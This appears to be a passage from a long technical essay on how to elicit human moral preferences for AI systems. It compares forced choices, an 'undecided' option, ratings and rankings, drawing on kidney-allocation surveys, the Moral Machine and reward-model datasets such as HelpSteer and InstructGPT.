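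Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose equal treatment. They asked British and American participants one question per dimension, such as whether driverless cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About 1,100 people had to pick one of the two, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Another 1,200 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the second group's most common answer on every dimension except the number of lives.

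A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would put women almost two units above men, a wider gap than the one between patients A and B in the earlier examples. Yet nearly everyone who was given the option wanted the car to ignore sex. The forced answers do show which sex people favor when they have to choose, but a car programmed with those scores would turn that slight preference into a rule for deciding who dies.

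Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray because the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third doesn't. They argued that an equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of that drop may come from a change of sample, as the second survey used only American online workers. In that survey, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

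The reply also presented unpublished data. After thirteen decisions, Moral Machine visitors could set a slider for each dimension, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment, and 585,531 people did. The most common position for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint. This was in line with the weak preferences for sex and fitness in the forced choices, but the same people's forced choices had favoured those of high status. For age, most people set the slider towards saving the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted age ignored. The sliders started from an estimate based on each visitor's own forced choices, which may have pulled the final positions towards those choices, though almost everyone moved at least one slider.

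Awad and colleagues allow that people may hold "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified", so that each method reveals a different part of them. The questions also differed. Participants in the Moral Machine judged what should happen in one accident, while Bigman and Gray asked what policy a car should follow. A person can want to save a child in a particular accident and still reject a policy of ranking lives by age.

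Bigman and Gray tested the choice of policy more directly by asking 993 people to choose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of people. But the second car combined all the personal features, so someone who wanted to save children but objected to ranking people by status had good reason to reject it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people want age alone to be considered.

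### Why people decline to choose

A third option helps only if researchers know what it means. The usual assumption is that people decline to choose when the options are about equal, so that an undecided vote can count as half a vote for each. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this with 15 kidney questions. Sixty people had to pick a patient, and 62 others could instead "flip a coin":

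| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to pick a patient and could not choose a coin flip, they gave the more popular patient 83% of their votes. Splitting the other group's coin votes evenly between the two patients predicts 77%, and discarding those votes predicts 89%. Both predictions differ from 83% by more than chance would explain. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the people who would have preferred a coin flip picked the more popular patient when they didn't have that option. They tended to favor that patient but didn't want this preference to decide who got the kidney.

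The clearest case involves two kidney patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues consistently found that when people had to choose, an overwhelming majority gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A hospital that relied on the forced choices would always put the patient who has one more drink a week second.

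To find out why people choose the coin, the team wrote down five possible reasons as response models. Each gives a score $S$ to every answer and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as Bradley–Terry:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{answer}}}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}+e^{S_{\text{coin}}}}$$

The models differ in how they set the scores. Here $\lambda$ is a personal threshold, and the score for B mirrors the score for A.

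| The person prefers a coin when | Score for A | Score for the coin | Best fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patients are close | $u_A-u_B$ | $\lambda$ | 29 people |
| the patients are far apart | $u_A-u_B$ | twice the gap, minus $\lambda$ | 11 |
| both patients have a weak claim | $u_A$ | $\lambda$ | 8 |
| both patients have a strong claim | $u_A$ | twice the lower utility, minus $\lambda$ | 22 |
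| neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | $\lambda$ | 0 |

Under the rule in the top row, with A 1.1 units above B and a threshold of 1, the person picks A 50% of the time, B 5% and the coin 45%. If the survey removes the coin, the same preferences can produce very different results, depending on what the person does when they would have chosen the coin. If they pick at random, A gets 72% of the choices. If they think again until they reach a decision, A gets 90%.

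The last column comes from a second survey, in which each person judged 40 pairs and could choose the coin. It covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once. A neural network fitted 30 of the remaining people best, but it had mostly memorized their answers and typically did worse than guessing on new ones. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so individual results are weak evidence. Still, no single reason accounts for everyone. Many people seem to have chosen the coin because they thought both patients deserved the kidney, not because they didn't care who got it.

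Forced answers provide almost no evidence about these reasons. The rules in the top two rows are opposites, yet they fitted a matching group's forced answers equally well, because they differ only in the score for the coin. McElfresh and colleagues also report that these two models fitted forced answers better than the standard one, and take this as evidence of hidden indecision. I would be cautious about that interpretation, because the team capped the size of the feature weights and both formulas in effect double the gap between the patients. The two models may have fitted better only because they could describe decisive people better.

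Language models have trouble with indecision too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning on human answers made models agree with people more and decline to choose more often, but they often declined in different cases than people would.

### Several priorities in one person

In the models above, each patient has a utility, and indecision is added afterwards. Flanigan and Si instead model a person as having several priorities that may conflict. Each priority $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$ and a utility function $u_j$ that scores a whole decision rule $F$, which specifies what to do in every case. One priority might be to save as many years of life as possible, and another to divide kidneys fairly between regions.

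A pairwise question asks about only one case, so the model has to connect the two levels. It does this in three steps:

1. Take some rule $F$, change only its decision in this case, and record how much better priority $j$ scores the rule when the kidney goes to A than when it goes to B. Repeat this for every possible rule.
2. Combine these differences into one number per priority, for instance by averaging them.
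3. Multiply each number by the priority's weight, then add up the evidence for A ($s_A$) and for B ($s_B$) separately.

The person is indifferent if there is little evidence on either side, and conflicted if there is plenty on both sides but neither clearly outweighs the other:

$$\text{indifferent: } s_A+s_B<\tau_r \qquad\qquad \text{conflicted: } |s_A-s_B|<\tau_\kappa\,(s_A+s_B)$$

The thresholds $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$ vary from person to person. Suppose both are 0.25 for one person. With evidence of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, the person is conflicted, because the difference of 0.1 is less than a quarter of the total, 0.9. With no evidence for A and 0.1 for B, they are indifferent. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers.

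Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are exactly the special case in which both thresholds are zero and applying a priority to one case gives a result that does not depend on what happens in the other cases.

### How a fair split disappears

In this small example, adapted from theirs, the verdict does depend on other cases. One kidney arrives on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each day the choice is between a different pair of patients, one from the north and one from the south, and all four have identical medical prospects. The survey respondent cares mainly about an even split between the regions (weight 0.9) and slightly prefers the north, where they live (weight 0.1).

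| Monday | Tuesday | Even split | North | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| north | south | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| south | north | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| south | south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the person is asked only about Monday's kidney. The preference for an even split favours the northern patient by 1 if Tuesday's kidney is sent south, and the southern patient by 1 if it is sent north. These effects cancel out, leaving only the slight preference for the north. The same happens when the question is only about Tuesday's kidney. A program fitted to these answers sends both kidneys north, which scores 0.10 when 0.95 was possible.

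More data would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every question, someone who holds it gives the same pattern of answers as someone who doesn't, apart from the amount of noise. They also show that proportional shares and equal treatment can cancel out completely in some settings. Under equal treatment, for example, a man and a woman with the same record should get the same result against the same rival, so whether she should win depends on whether he did.

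A priority that only partly cancels out can be just as misleading. Suppose the person cares only that 55% of kidneys go north and 45% south, and their dislike of a departure from those shares grows faster than the departure itself. They would then find an all-southern outcome slightly worse than an all-northern one, so on balance they favour the northern patient in each question. The fitted program again sends every kidney north, although the person wanted close to an even split.

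These are theorems and worked examples, so they hold whenever their assumptions do. The most questionable assumption is that people treat every possible outcome in the other cases alike. Someone who believes southern patients usually lose out might pick the southern patient in a single question to make up for it. The concern would then affect the answer, but it would appear in a standard model as a preference for southerners.

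The obvious remedy is to ask about more than one case at a time. The question "One kidney to each region, or both to the north?" is still a pairwise choice, and one answer to it would settle the example. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. They have not yet fully worked out the method, and someone would have to translate each stated priority into a formula.

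### Letting people answer "undecided"

Flanigan and Si's results on indecision come from simulations. Their artificial respondents had priorities that each concerned one of five features and did not depend on other cases. The program used active learning to estimate the weights.

The first set of simulations forced undecided respondents to choose. Some tossed a coin, some went by the most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program assumed the Bradley–Terry model, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were usually still good, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of what was at stake on average. The worst single case lost 17% to 39%, so a low average loss can still include serious mistakes for a few patients.

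In the other set, respondents could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the error was 0.16 after 100 questions. When the program discarded questions that respondents could not decide, the error was 0.34. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent barely sped up learning, so one "undecided" button would be enough. Forced answers did better only when respondents were undecided about most things.

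The main weakness of these simulations is that the artificial respondents report their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Real people may press "undecided" to avoid the effort or discomfort of deciding. When Flanigan and Si coded transcripts of the kidney interviews, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, in 18 of 20 people. That suggests the feeling is common, but not that people would report it accurately. In McElfresh and colleagues' first survey, 30% of answers were for the coin, and it's impossible to tell from the data how many of those came from people who just wanted to move on. A survey could follow each "undecided" by asking which way the person leans, which would keep the information that a forced choice gives without treating the lean as a decision.

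## Rating one option at a time

A person who can't decide between two kidney patients may think that both deserve the kidney or that neither does. Ratings distinguish these cases because the person judges each patient separately and can give both 90 out of 100, or both 10. The numbers are harder to interpret than a choice, though, because people use the scale differently.

### Two models of a rating

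The ordered-response model treats a rating as a latent utility cut into categories. As in Thurstone's law, looking at a patient gives the person an impression that varies around the utility $u$. On a scale from 1 to 5, the person has four thresholds that divide the possible impressions into five ranges, and the rating is the number of the range in which the impression falls:

$$P(\text{rating}=k)=F(c_k-u)-F(c_{k-1}-u)$$

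Here $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the thresholds, and $F(x)$ is the probability that the random part of the impression is below $x$. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which applies the model to reward models, describes two common versions: the ordered logit model, which uses a logistic curve for $F$, and the ordered probit model, which uses a normal curve. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the probit version and notes one advantage, which is that seeing a 5 also makes a 4 more likely next time because a single utility governs all the categories.

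Suppose two people both put a patient's utility at 1, but one has higher thresholds than the other. The probit model gives these chances for each rating:

| | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Strict | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |

A third person with the lenient thresholds and a utility of 0 would give the same ratings as the strict person, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether someone demands more before giving a 5 or assigns the patient a lower utility.

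The other approach takes the rating as a number and fits it by regression:

$$r_{ji}=\alpha_j u_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ji}$$

In the regression model, person $j$'s rating of patient $i$ is the patient's utility, stretched by $\alpha_j$ and shifted by $\beta_j$, plus an error. The program finds the values that minimize the sum of squared errors. Regression is simple and suits scales from 0 to 100, where a threshold model would need far too many thresholds. But it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. If a person reserves the top rating of 5 for extraordinary cases, the step from 4 to 5 is larger than the step from 3 to 4, and regression will underestimate it.

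### Strict and lenient raters

Here are the ratings that a strict and a lenient person might give the three patients from the running example:

| Patient | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 75 |
| A | 20 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 60 |

Both raters put the options in the same order. But if the strict rater sees only B and the lenient rater sees only A, A wins 70 to 30, although both think B has the stronger claim. Even C would beat B if the lenient rater saw it instead of A.

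The usual corrections try to put everyone's ratings on a common scale. Centring subtracts each person's average rating, which removes a constant shift. Rescaling also divides by the spread of the person's ratings. In this example, the lenient rater uses half as much of the scale as the other, and after both steps the two sets of ratings are identical. A third option is to estimate each person's thresholds.

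All of these need several ratings per person, and centring also needs people to have rated comparable patients. If the strict rater sees A and B while the lenient rater sees A and C, centring can give A a score of −5 from the first and +5 from the second, because it treats a difference between the patients as a difference between the raters. Thresholds need even more data, because someone who never gives a 1 provides little evidence about their lowest threshold.

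The distortion may not be linear either. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) give an example where one reviewer's 0.2 corresponds to another's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the other's 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 1, a straight line through those two points would run off the scale just beyond them. They also quote John Langford, program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

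### Correcting with few ratings

One way to cope with few ratings is shrinkage, which trusts a person's own estimate only as far as the data support it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits a line from its scores to each person's ratings. The program then pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average, keeping this share of the person's own estimate:

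$$\omega_j=\frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people}+\text{uncertainty about person }j}$$

If the two quantities are equal, a person's estimate moves halfway to the average. An estimate based on many ratings has little uncertainty, so it barely moves.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies from 0 to 100. For 1,394 participants, the error in predicting ratings not used for fitting was 25.5 points with one common line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line per person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the common line, and the offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%. Shrinkage did worse than the common line with three ratings per person and began to beat it at about five. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty ratings per person to do so.

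Predictions became less accurate for 28% of participants. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities, because the method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. Correcting by demographic group instead would not have worked. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably linked to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

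This kind of correction only stretches and shifts a person's scores, so it almost never changes which of two replies the model predicts that person will prefer. On PRISM, the model picked the preferred reply 68.3% of the time both with and without the correction. The correction matters when scores from different people are combined, or when training depends on the size of a score.

It is less clear whether the correction removes differences in how people use the scale or differences in opinion. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts to an AI system were. Someone whose ratings are all 20 points above average may use the scale differently, or may be more worried about harm. Raj's method reduced prediction error on these ratings by 9.7%, which it could do in either case. The cause doesn't matter for predicting a person's next rating, but it does matter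 if a developer combines the ratings to decide which prompts a chatbot should refuse, because the correction may then remove people's opinions and not just quirks in how they use the scale. Differences in opinion seem to be at least part of the cause, since people's education and experience of toxic content helped explain their disagreements, and how much these traits mattered depended on the prompt.

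### Whether to keep the numbers

When researchers can't estimate how people use the scale, the common advice is to discard the numbers and keep only each person's order. That works for the table above, where both raters put B first, A second and C third. But if each rater has seen only one patient, there is no order to keep, and a researcher who follows the advice can only guess.

Wang and Shah show that the numbers can still help. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives the better item a higher score. Picking the item with the higher score can fail. With the ratings in the table, this rule always picks the lenient rater's patient, who is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats a coin toss in every such case.

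A rule that includes some chance does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(\text{gap})}{2}$$

where $w$ is any function that increases with the gap between the scores and stays between 0 and 1. With $w=\text{gap}/(\text{gap}+50)$, the rule gives these results for patients A and B:

| Assignment | Scores | Gap | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rates A, lenient rates B | A 20, B 75 | 55 | 76% |
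| Strict rates B, lenient rates A | B 30, A 70 | 40 | 28% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule picks B 52% of the time. It picks B more than half the time because the gap is larger when the lenient rater sees the better patient. In that assignment leniency and merit both widen the gap, while in the other they partly cancel out.

The theorem guarantees only that the gain is above zero, and here it is two percentage points. The rule is also less accurate than picking the higher score when people are well calibrated. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, although picking the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a full point to every score, the rule made 9% fewer errors than a coin toss, and picking the higher score was no better than chance.

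Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items. If each reviewer scores one random pair, and every true ranking is equally likely, a method that uses the scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only their order. So the advice to discard the numbers is wrong as a general rule. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, cite Wang and Shah's work as the only work they know that argues for ratings over comparisons. That slightly overstates Wang and Shah's claim, because they compare ratings with the order those ratings imply, and don't claim that a researcher should ask for ratings.

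The result requires that reviewers receive items at random and that their scores follow their own order of preference, although the basic result still holds with some noise. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, in which a person's ratings may contradict the order they would give, and many online moral surveys resemble such tasks. A more serious problem for moral questions is that the theorem assumes each item has a single true value that all reviewers perceive. This assumption suits marking exams much better than measuring values, because if the strict rater really thinks that A deserves the kidney more than B, there is no correct order to recover from the scores.

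### When everything gets a high rating

Ratings also lose information at the top of the scale. Suppose two patients have utilities of 3 and 4, and a person with the lenient thresholds above rates both. Both patients get a 5 about 93% of the time. If the same person compared the two directly with the same amount of noise, Thurstone's model predicts that the person would pick the one with the higher utility 76% of the time.

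Ratings are saturated when many options have the maximum score, which is most harmful when the goal is to find the best of many good options. Fageot and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that must rank its top 1% of items accurately when many of them already have the maximum score. They also note that rating a climate denier's claims as harmful and a climate expert's as reliable may take no effort, while choosing the better of two good explanations takes more thought and gives the system more information.

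More points on a rating scale help only if raters use them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges asked for a rating from 1 to 10 mostly answered between 7 and 9. Short scales can also hide preferences when people rate text. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA had annotators rate pairs of chatbot replies from 0 to 4 and then compare them. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

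Survey researchers call it non-differentiation when a person gives several items the same rating. Surveys about values are especially prone to it because most people approve of most values. Someone who rates free elections, independent courts and a free press all 10 out of 10 may be answering carelessly, or may mean all three ratings. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) calls the second case "valid straightlining".

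Centring and rescaling cannot recover a difference that the person never reported. After centring, all three values score zero, and rescaling would mean dividing by zero. The answers do show that the person wants all three protected, but they give an AI system no basis for trading one against another. In the same study's survey experiment about liberal democracy, comparing values in pairs took longer than rating them but gave more reliable measurements. The comparisons also had higher construct validity, meaning they better captured what they were supposed to measure. Ranking is another remedy, since it forces people to put one value ahead of another.

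### An absolute level

If a kidney transplant would give one patient three more weeks of life and another five, most people forced to choose would probably pick the second. Ratings of 5 and 8 out of 100 would show that they think neither patient should get the kidney, provided the survey explains what a very low rating means.

The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between utilities, so a reward model trained with it can show which of two replies is better but not whether either is good. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) points out this problem and adds an outside option, which an annotator can choose instead of any of the replies. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over the outside option, and a score below zero means that the reply is unacceptable. Conversely, Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary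 option at a neutral level, and their program estimates that level. A score gets its absolute level from this fixed reference point, which a comparison can also supply if it allows "neither".

Developers don't always train on answers that reject both replies. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators mark "Neither response is valid" but excluded those answers before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed a whole pair if even one annotator had marked it that way. Excluding these pairs makes sense for a model that only has to pick the better reply, but the model never learns from the clearest cases in which both replies are bad.

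Centring causes a similar loss. It gives everyone the same average, so a person who finds nearly every option unacceptable looks like someone who finds nearly every option fine. Researchers who use ratings to find out what people will accept should therefore be reluctant to centre them. Describing points on the scale concretely, for example by labelling zero "should not receive a transplant at all", would be safer because the ratings would depend less on each person's private thresholds. Strict and lenient people will still differ, but some of that difference will be real disagreement about what should count as acceptable.

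### Reward models trained on ratings

The HelpSteer2 data allow a fairly direct comparison of ratings and choices as training data, because annotators gave both for the same replies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one reward model to predict helpfulness ratings by regression, and others to predict choices with the Bradley–Terry model. They tested all of them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two replies the higher score:

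| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The team concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators reported. The differences are small, and RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two replies in the right order, so a model gets no credit for getting the absolute level right.

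That level lets a developer discard every reply below a fixed score, because the rating-trained model's scores mostly stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). The best choice-trained model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the same benchmark, and each was meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. But a rating-trained model has to apply one standard across every topic and level of difficulty. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls this the main weakness of models that score replies one at a time. It advises treating their scores as a relative ranking unless somebody has checked the absolute values.

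NVIDIA's later work moved away from numerical ratings. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially for narrow qualities such as conciseness. Its method still judges one reply at a time, but with a yes or no on a named principle, such as whether the information is accurate. A language model extracted these verdicts from annotators' written comments. The resulting reward model scored 83.6 on the benchmark RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data.

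Most of that gain seems to come from the principles. A model trained on a single yes-or-no question, whether the reply was helpful, scored only 79.9 and 71.4. The researchers also helped the full model in the tests by giving it a suitable principle for each category of question. And they made the verdicts cleaner by removing the hard ones. They dropped the 13.8% that were "partially", then kept a principle only if every annotator of that reply had raised something similar, which left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million. For a moral question, that filter would remove any consideration that mattered to only one annotator.

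## Ranking several options at once

Ranking requires a person to say which patient should come first, whereas someone rating patients can avoid that choice by giving every patient 90 out of 100. Ranking four patients also gives six pairwise comparisons at once, so AI developers have used rankings to collect them faster.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the strongest claim among all the patients, then the strongest among those who are left, and so on until one patient remains. At each step, a patient's chance is their score ($e^u$, as in the Bradley–Terry model) divided by the total score of everyone still available:

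$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{u_{(k)}}}{e^{u_{(k)}}+e^{u_{(k+1)}}+\dots+e^{u_{(K)}}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $u_{(k)}$ is the utility of the option in place $k$. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, A, B and C had utilities of 2.20, 1.10 and 0, which correspond to scores of 9, 3 and 1. Suppose patient D has a utility of 0.69, or a score of 2. The probability that the person ranks them A, B, D, C is

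$$\frac{9}{9+3+2+1}\times\frac{3}{3+2+1}\times\frac{2}{2+1} = 0.60\times0.50\times0.67 = 0.20$$

This is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, but the person would give it only one time in five. The reverse order has a probability of about 0.2%.

The model assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. If the list contains only A and B, B comes first 25% of the time. If a third patient identical to A joins, the model puts B first only 14% of the time, because B's score of 3 is now out of a total of 21 instead of 12. But someone who thinks B's extra years outweigh A's dependant will think the same about A's double, so B's chance should hardly change. The same problem can arise with chatbot replies, since several replies from one model may be near copies.

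### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of $K$ options implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four options give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Developers can split rankings into these pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Their contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt.

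When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned the training examples too closely and predicted new comparisons less accurately. Each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. The team then processed all the pairs from one prompt together, which stopped the overfitting and required less computation because the model processed each reply only once.

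The pairs in a ranking aren't independent, even when they are processed together. If a person ranks A above B and B above D, then A is also above D. Six separate answers about four patients could come out in 64 ways, 40 of which contain a cycle, but ranking the four allows only 24 orders. A researcher who counts the six pairs as separate answers will therefore be too confident in the estimated utilities.

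The Plackett–Luce model shows by how much. If the options are equally good, the true variance of the estimates is $(K+1)/3$ times what this researcher would calculate:

| Options ranked | Pairs | Independent answers they are worth | Margin of error should be wider by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 29% |
| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 63% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 83% |

Ouyang and colleagues' training formula divides by the number of pairs. If this gives every ranking the same total weight, a ranking of nine options counts no more than a ranking of four, although it contains about three times as much evidence.

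Instead of splitting rankings into pairs, a researcher can fit the Plackett–Luce model to whole rankings. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that both methods approach the true reward function as data accumulate, provided that people's rankings follow the model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Splitting works because the Plackett–Luce model implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair. But with enough data, fitting whole rankings gives smaller errors. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the difference was larger for nine options than for four.

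The theory implies that when the options are equally good, splitting needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy. That is a small drawback if splitting makes the software simpler. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so they don't show which method works better when real people rank in some other way.

### Naming only the best and the worst

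In best–worst scaling, people see a small set of options, usually four, and name only the best and the worst. If someone names B as best and C as worst among the four patients, the answer shows their preference in every pair except A and D. Researchers often score an option by the share of times people called it best minus the share of times they called it worst. A survey typically needs one and a half to two sets per option, so the eight profiles in the kidney exchange study would need 12 to 16 sets instead of 28 pairs.

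Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers rated how positive each term was from −4 to 4, with 20 ratings per term. Workers also picked the most positive and most negative terms from sets of four, until there were as many answers as ratings. The researchers then randomly split each dataset in half, scored the terms separately from each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

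This correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. When workers rated the same term twice, they changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. The team did not report a similar test for best–worst answers.

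Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that best–worst scaling matched the reliability of ratings with only 30% as many answers, but each answer required a worker to read four terms and make two picks. When the two methods were equally reliable, workers had seen each term about 12 times in best–worst sets and 10 times for ratings. So best–worst scaling may save little effort unless people can judge four terms together faster than one by one. The researchers did not measure mental effort, which they considered outside the scope of the study.

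There are two further reasons for caution with moral questions. First, the correlation shows that two groups of people produce similar average scores, but it doesn't show that any one person has a stable view. Second, the scores are relative, so an option that everyone finds acceptable can get the lowest possible score if people always pick it as the worst in its set. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the method from single words to whole tweets, but judging how strongly a tweet expresses anger is easier than deciding which of four patients has the weakest claim to a kidney.

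### Should people rank their values or rate them?

Researchers who study values have long disagreed about whether to use rankings or ratings. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach gave people two lists of eighteen values each, one of goals in life and one of ways to behave, and asked them to rank each list. Shalom Schwartz, another social psychologist, had people rate each value separately.

Supporters of ranking argue that values guide decisions mainly when they compete, and that people who can rate everything as important may avoid thinking about priorities. Supporters of rating reply that people can hold two values equally strongly, or hold values that seldom conflict. Ratings are also quicker to give and easier to analyse.

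In 1985, Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* compared rating with ranking using the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. A working paper on the same experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, analyses answers from 973 parents about 13 qualities a child might have. Some parents rated each quality from 1 to 5. The others gave a partial ranking by picking the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those.

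Ratings and rankings gave almost the same average results. Honesty came first in both, and the two orders had a correlation of 0.97. But the two formats differed in how individuals' values were related. In the ratings, parents who valued self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, also tended to value conformity, such as obedience and good manners (a correlation of 0.68). In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single scale.

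The working paper suggests that the positive correlation arose because some parents rated everything highly. That is plausible, but rankings force a trade-off, because a parent who puts curiosity first can't also put obedience first. If a list contained only these two kinds of quality, ranking self-direction higher would mean ranking conformity equally lower, even for parents who wanted both. Neither correlation therefore shows whether parents think the two conflict.

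Next, the researchers tested how well parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted their preference for self-direction over conformity. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings, which the working paper presents as evidence for ranking. However, the test favoured rankings, because earlier studies had established these predictors using only rankings and because the outcome was the relative priority that a ranking measures directly. The statistical model of the rankings also fitted the data poorly.

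Other evidence is mixed. The working paper's review reports that rankings of Rokeach's values were slightly more stable over time than ratings, but that one study found ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, also concluded that ratings were more valid. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, note that research on parental values suggests the survey format affects how values correlate with each other and with other traits, contrary to what some researchers had hoped.

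### Ties and values that don't conflict

Like a forced choice, a strict ranking doesn't allow ties, so a parent who cares equally about honesty and responsibility must still put one first. If such parents choose at random, the two qualities will come out about equal in a large survey. But if they all pick whichever quality is listed first, the model will treat the order of the list as a preference, a problem that allowing ties solves.

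Rankings, like pairwise choices, show only how options compare with each other, so a parent who thinks all 13 qualities are essential and a parent who thinks none of them matters much can give the same ranking.

Rankings of abstract values are also hard to interpret. Someone who ranks honesty above kindness probably doesn't mean that a chatbot should always choose honesty, even when the dishonesty would be slight and the truth cruel. In most conversations, the chatbot can be both honest and kind. Ranking concrete options avoids part of this problem because people can judge a particular conflict.

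### Longer lists

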